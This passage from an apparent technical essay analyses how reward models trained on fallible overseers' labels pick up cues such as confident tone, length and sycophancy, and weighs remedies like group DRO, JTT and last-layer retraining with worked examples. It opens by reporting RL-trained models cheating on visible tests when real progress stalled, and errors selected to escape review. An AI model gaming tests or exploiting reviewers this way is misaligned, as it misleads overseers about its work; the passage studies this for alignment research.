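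*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the reverse in one comparison. It trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible, then tested them on two sets of programming problems. The models cheated less on the harder set, where at most 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The paper suggests that cheating is also harder on difficult problems. During training, two of the models began cheating when their true performance stopped improving, and two others began as their true performance fell. This fits the idea that a policy improves its work while that is the easiest way to raise its score, and turns to cheating when it isn't.

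None of these studies measured how human misjudgment changes as a policy trains on increasingly hard tasks that people can't easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it would get worse, using AI-written research as its example. Training on human feedback selects research that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. Human researchers make errors too, but their errors haven't been selected as directly for escaping review. AI systems can also produce far more work than people can read carefully, which pressures reviewers to check each piece faster.

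## What the known remedies require of the labels

Reviewers with less time for each answer will catch fewer misleading ones, so a remedy is most useful if it tolerates imperfect labels. Researchers developed the standard remedies for spurious correlation on datasets such as Waterbirds, where nearly all labels are correct. In the set of 1,000 answers, an overseer with a catch rate of 0.3 labels 30 of the 100 misleading answers by quality and 70 by the cue. The quality rule then matches 930 labels and the cue rule matches 970.

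### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the group where the model currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

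Here *g* is a group, *n_g* is its size, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious attribute, and give every group the same weight.
2. Compute the model's loss on an example, and raise the weight of its group by an amount that grows with the loss.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model on that example, with a step proportional to its group's weight.
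5. Repeat with new examples, so that groups with high losses get the most attention.

Group DRO requires someone to know what the cue is and record it for every training example. It also needs strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that without it, a large network fits every training image, so no group has a high loss. On the celebrity photos, group DRO without strong regularization scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Making the penalty on large weights 1,000 times stronger than usual raised that to 86.7%.

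The effect of wrong labels depends on how the developer forms the groups. Sagawa and colleagues use the recorded label and the attribute, which here means the overseer's label and the answer's tone. Mislabeled answers then end up in the majority groups:

| Overseer's label | Tone | Answers | Wrong labels | Quality rule's error rate | Cue rule's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | confident | 492 | 42 | 8.5% | 0% |
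| Bad | unsure | 478 | 28 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Bad | confident | 18 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Good | unsure | 12 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The quality rule's worst-group error rate is 8.5% and the cue rule's is 100%, so group DRO favours the quality rule even though the cue rule matches more labels overall. An overseer who follows the cue in most misleading cases can therefore still supply a usable signal through the few where they go against it.

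That signal is easily lost if the overseer also makes careless mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 6% of the 900 ordinary answers at random. Then 27 good, confident answers labeled "bad" join the 18 in the third row, and the quality rule gets 60% of that group wrong, which is worse than guessing. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often disagreed with each other, so errors of this size are plausible. Like reweighting, group DRO can't penalize the overseer rule, because that rule matches the labels in every group.

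### Upweighting the first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* avoids recording the cue for every training example. Its method (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set that contains each of those examples several times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on the new set.

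JTT relies on the observation that a limited model learns an easy cue first, so its mistakes are mostly on minority examples. On four image and text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

A mistake here means a disagreement with the recorded label. If the labels are imperfect, the examples that JTT repeats depend on what the first model learned:

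| What the first model follows | Disagreements with the overseer | Labels on those answers | Effect of repeating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | 30 | correct | helps the quality rule |
| Quality | 70 | wrong | helps the cue rule |
| The overseer rule | 0 | none | none |

If the first model follows the cue and each of the 30 answers counts λ times, the quality rule matches 900 + 30λ labels and the cue rule matches 970. The quality rule matches more once λ exceeds 70/30. In general, λ must exceed (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is the catch rate. This threshold is 9 at a catch rate of 0.1 and 99 at 0.01.

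Upweighting does harm if the first model follows quality, because the labels it disagrees with are then the overseer's mistakes. At λ = 5 the cue rule matches a weighted total of 900 + 350 = 1,250 labels and the quality rule still matches 930, so training pushes the final model harder toward copying those mistakes. This can happen even with a good overseer. At a catch rate of 0.8, only 20 labels are wrong, but giving each a weight above four makes the cue rule's total higher than the quality rule's.

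Random mistakes set an upper limit on the useful weight λ. With the same 6% of ordinary answers mislabeled, a first model that follows the cue also disagrees with those 54 labels, so JTT repeats them. Once λ exceeds about 16, the repeated mistakes outweigh the 846 correct labels on ordinary answers. So a suitable weight exists only if the overseer's catch rate is higher than their error rate on ordinary answers. That is a weak requirement, but the developer still has to find a weight in the useful range without knowing either rate.

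JTT's developers chose the weight and when to stop the first model by measuring worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. They found this step essential. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that the method can also fail if the first model overfits, because that model then makes few mistakes to collect. A large model that has memorised the overseer's labels would have this problem.

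### Retraining the last layer

A classifier's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a decision. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed correcting only that layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold.
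4. Train a new last layer on that set alone.

The method works if ordinary training has already taught the network to recognise birds as well as backgrounds, because then only the weights on those features need to change. It matched the best results on standard benchmarks. On large image models, it took minutes on a single graphics processor and significantly reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures.

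*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) used a related procedure that sets aside part of the training data for the final layer, so that this layer learns from examples the earlier layers have not already fitted.

The labels in the small set must follow quality. Suppose a developer collects 50 ordinary and 50 misleading answers and has the same overseer label them. The overseer catches 30% of misleading answers, so the cue rule matches 50 + 35 = 85 of the labels and the quality rule matches 50 + 15 = 65. Balancing widens the cue rule's lead from 4 percentage points to 20 because the overseer mislabels a larger share of the balanced set.

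Correct labels may not be enough if the features are poor. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Networks also sometimes discard important information before the last layer, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained a classifier on features selected from all the layers and found significant gains on several benchmarks. A reward model trained on an overseer's labels could lose information about quality in the same way, because that information does little to help predict the labels when the catch rate is low.

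### Corrections built for reward models

Researchers have also built corrections for reward models. The simplest kind requires the developer to name the cues. PRISM, the method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, can handle several at once. A simple measure such as word count, or a language model acting as judge, records how much of each cue an answer has. PRISM then changes the pairwise loss to

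$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K\big)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_j \text{corr}(r,\,\text{cue}_j)^2$$

*K* is close to 1 when two answers have similar cues and close to 0 when the cues differ. Subtracting it makes the reward model score the winner higher by a larger margin when the cues can't explain the choice. The last term penalises any correlation between the scores and the named cues. The paper reports better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and less reliance on shortcuts in the policies trained with the reward model.

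Naming the cue can help even when most labels on misleading cases are wrong. In the example, if the reward model can't use tone at all, the quality rule is the best one left, with 930 matches. But good answers usually look good, so scoring all 1,000 answers purely by quality would give scores that have a correlation of 0.8 with tone. A strong correlation penalty would therefore push the reward model away from the correct scores.

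CausalRM is designed to work without anyone naming the cues. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. A second predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. Another part of the loss discourages unnecessary information in the causal part. They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

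"Causal" here means useful for predicting the preference labels. If the overseer labels by quality and the model measures quality exactly, tone adds nothing to the prediction, so the method can drop it. At a catch rate of 0.3, tone predicts the labels better than quality does, so it belongs in the part that sets the score. The method can therefore remove features that the labels don't reward, but it can't identify which rewarded features are cues.

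*Style-Debiased DPO* uses a judge model to check the facts instead. It addresses the narrower task of making a model recall facts from documents it has trained on. Each pair contains a reference answer and the model's own answer. In about two thirds of pairs, both have the facts right and differ only in style, so ordinary DPO would train the model away from correct answers. When the judge finds that the facts agree, training reverses the preference and gives the pair a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of pairs in which the judge found a factual error. At *p* = 1/3 the weight is one half.

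Any factual error the judge misses then trains the model to prefer its own wrong answer over the reference. If the judge catches a share *c* of a given type of error, the net push against that error at the start of training is proportional to *c* − (1 − *c*)*p*/(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *c* is greater than *p*. With *p* at one third, a judge that flags 30% of fluent errors would slightly reinforce them. Reference answers and source documents would probably help the judge catch more errors, but developers have neither for most open-ended questions.

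### Rewarding behaviours from a list

Labels can also be used to estimate how much raters value each behaviour, leaving the developer to decide which of those values to keep. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave. A language model turned it into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The researchers then trained on 89 of them as follows:

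1. A judge model scores several candidate answers on each item and ranks the answers by overall preference.
2. A linear model finds the item weights that best predict the rankings.
3. The developer changes the weights of selected items.
4. The policy trains on the answer with the highest weighted score for each prompt.

A judge can't identify sycophancy from one answer, because agreement may be sincere. The researchers therefore generated answers to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion, and the judge scored whether the substance changed. This resembles the earlier two-part test for a spurious feature.

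The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. Penalising it made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics excluded from training. In another experiment, the preference labels had a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced it, while the list-based rewards passed on much less of it.

The developer's decision to penalise sycophancy applies to every answer, so it can override thousands of labels that reward sycophancy. However, the judge still has to score the other items correctly. If fluent but false answers earn high scores for accuracy, no choice of weights will help. In these experiments, the model in training also scored and ranked the answers, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

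### When removing one cue strengthens another

A correction can also work as intended on the chosen cue and still make answers worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model while subtracting points for length, and ran each setting four times.

| Points subtracted per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on trivia questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
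|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also got more trivia questions wrong while stating more confidence. The researchers' explanation is that reward models tend to favour confident answers over hedged ones, and that hedging takes up words. They did not measure whether the policy's reliance on confidence had increased. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the fall in accuracy, so other effects of the penalty may have contributed. The interval for the fall in accuracy was wide at the strongest penalty (29% to 52%).

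Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models, with each model picking the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The calibration method, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve that predicts the reward from an answer's length, then subtracts that prediction from the reward. The other method, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. Three of the second method's developers also worked on this comparison.

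Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The table shows the correlation within prompts on general instructions. It also shows how often the answers selected after the correction beat those selected without it, in a comparison that adjusts for length.

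| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | Win rate | After removing the direction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
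| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

After calibration, the within-prompt correlation with answer length was stronger in three of the four newer models, and all four favoured shorter answers. On school arithmetic problems, the correlation was stronger in all four, but they favoured longer answers. The effect on answer quality was less clear. Win rates fell slightly below 50% for two of the five models, rose slightly above 50% for two, and stayed about even for one.

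Differences between prompts can explain the failure. Suppose rewards rise by 1 point per 100 words across all answers but by only 0.3 points among answers to the same prompt, because some prompts attract answers that are both longer and better rated. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words then penalizes longer answers to the same prompt by 0.7 points for every extra 100 words.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can't rule out such failures, even if it records the true quality of every answer. They apply the same correction to the same reward model with four different starting policies, using an identical test set each time. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the longer answers a policy writes tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The result depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that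 policy and the developer knows the strength of the drift penalty, reweighting them gives an estimate of the outcome, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the policy rarely writes.

"Substitution" here covers any change in an untargeted cue when quality fails to improve. In the proof's example, the other cue becomes rarer, so the length-penalty experiment is better evidence that one cue can replace another.

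The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it for selection or training with at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Measuring correctness requires labels that follow quality, so a developer with fallible overseers would have to get better labels for the test even if the correction itself did not need them.

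### Removing a cue inside the model

Fein and colleagues' method requires only long and short answers to the same prompts, without judgments of quality. It moved the within-prompt correlation between reward and length towards zero in all five reward models. Selected answers improved slightly for four of the five, but the win rate for the Allen Institute model fell to 46.2%. That model already favoured shorter answers, so it had little reliance on length to remove, and the deleted direction may have carried useful information.

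Other methods look for cues that nobody named in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into many small features, looked at the text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier then relied much less on gender. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) removes chosen directions in the model's internal activity during training, so that the model can't learn to use them.

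These methods still require human judgment, but about features instead of answers. The judgment is easier for gender in a biography than for persuasiveness, because an argument may be persuasive for good reasons, and the same internal features may respond to both a convincing tone and a sound argument. Removing one cue can also lead a model to rely on another, as may have happened with the length penalty.

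### Buying a few careful judgments

A developer can also pay experts to re-judge a small share of the answers. Suppose an expert re-judges 100 of the 1,000, picked at random, and gets them all right. About 10 will be misleading, and the expert will correct the overseer's label on about 7 of them. Replacing the old labels with the new ones barely helps, since the cue rule still matches more labels (963) than the quality rule does (937).

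The expert's labels must therefore count for more:

| How much each expert label counts | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 3.6 times an ordinary label | the overseer rule, with the cue rule ahead of quality |
| Between 3.6 and 9 times | the overseer rule, with quality ahead of the cue rule |
| More than 9 times | the quality rule |

The weight of 9 is the ratio of 63 to 7. The quality rule disagrees with the 63 wrong labels that the expert didn't check, and the overseer rule disagrees with the 7 that the expert corrected. Retraining only the last layer on the expert's answers amounts to ignoring the other 900 labels. The quality rule then matches all 100 of the expert's answers, the overseer rule 93 and the cue rule 90. Unlike upweighting the overseer's own labels, this gives the model evidence against the overseer rule, although that evidence is only seven answers.

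Experts can make more of these corrections if they check the right answers. In the example, the 70 wrong labels are all among the 970 answers where label and cue agree, about one in 14. The 30 labels that go against the cue are already correct, so having experts check them would yield no corrections. A developer could narrow the search by sending experts the answers on which the first overseer disagrees with a second overseer who has different weaknesses, or with a model that has retained some information about quality.
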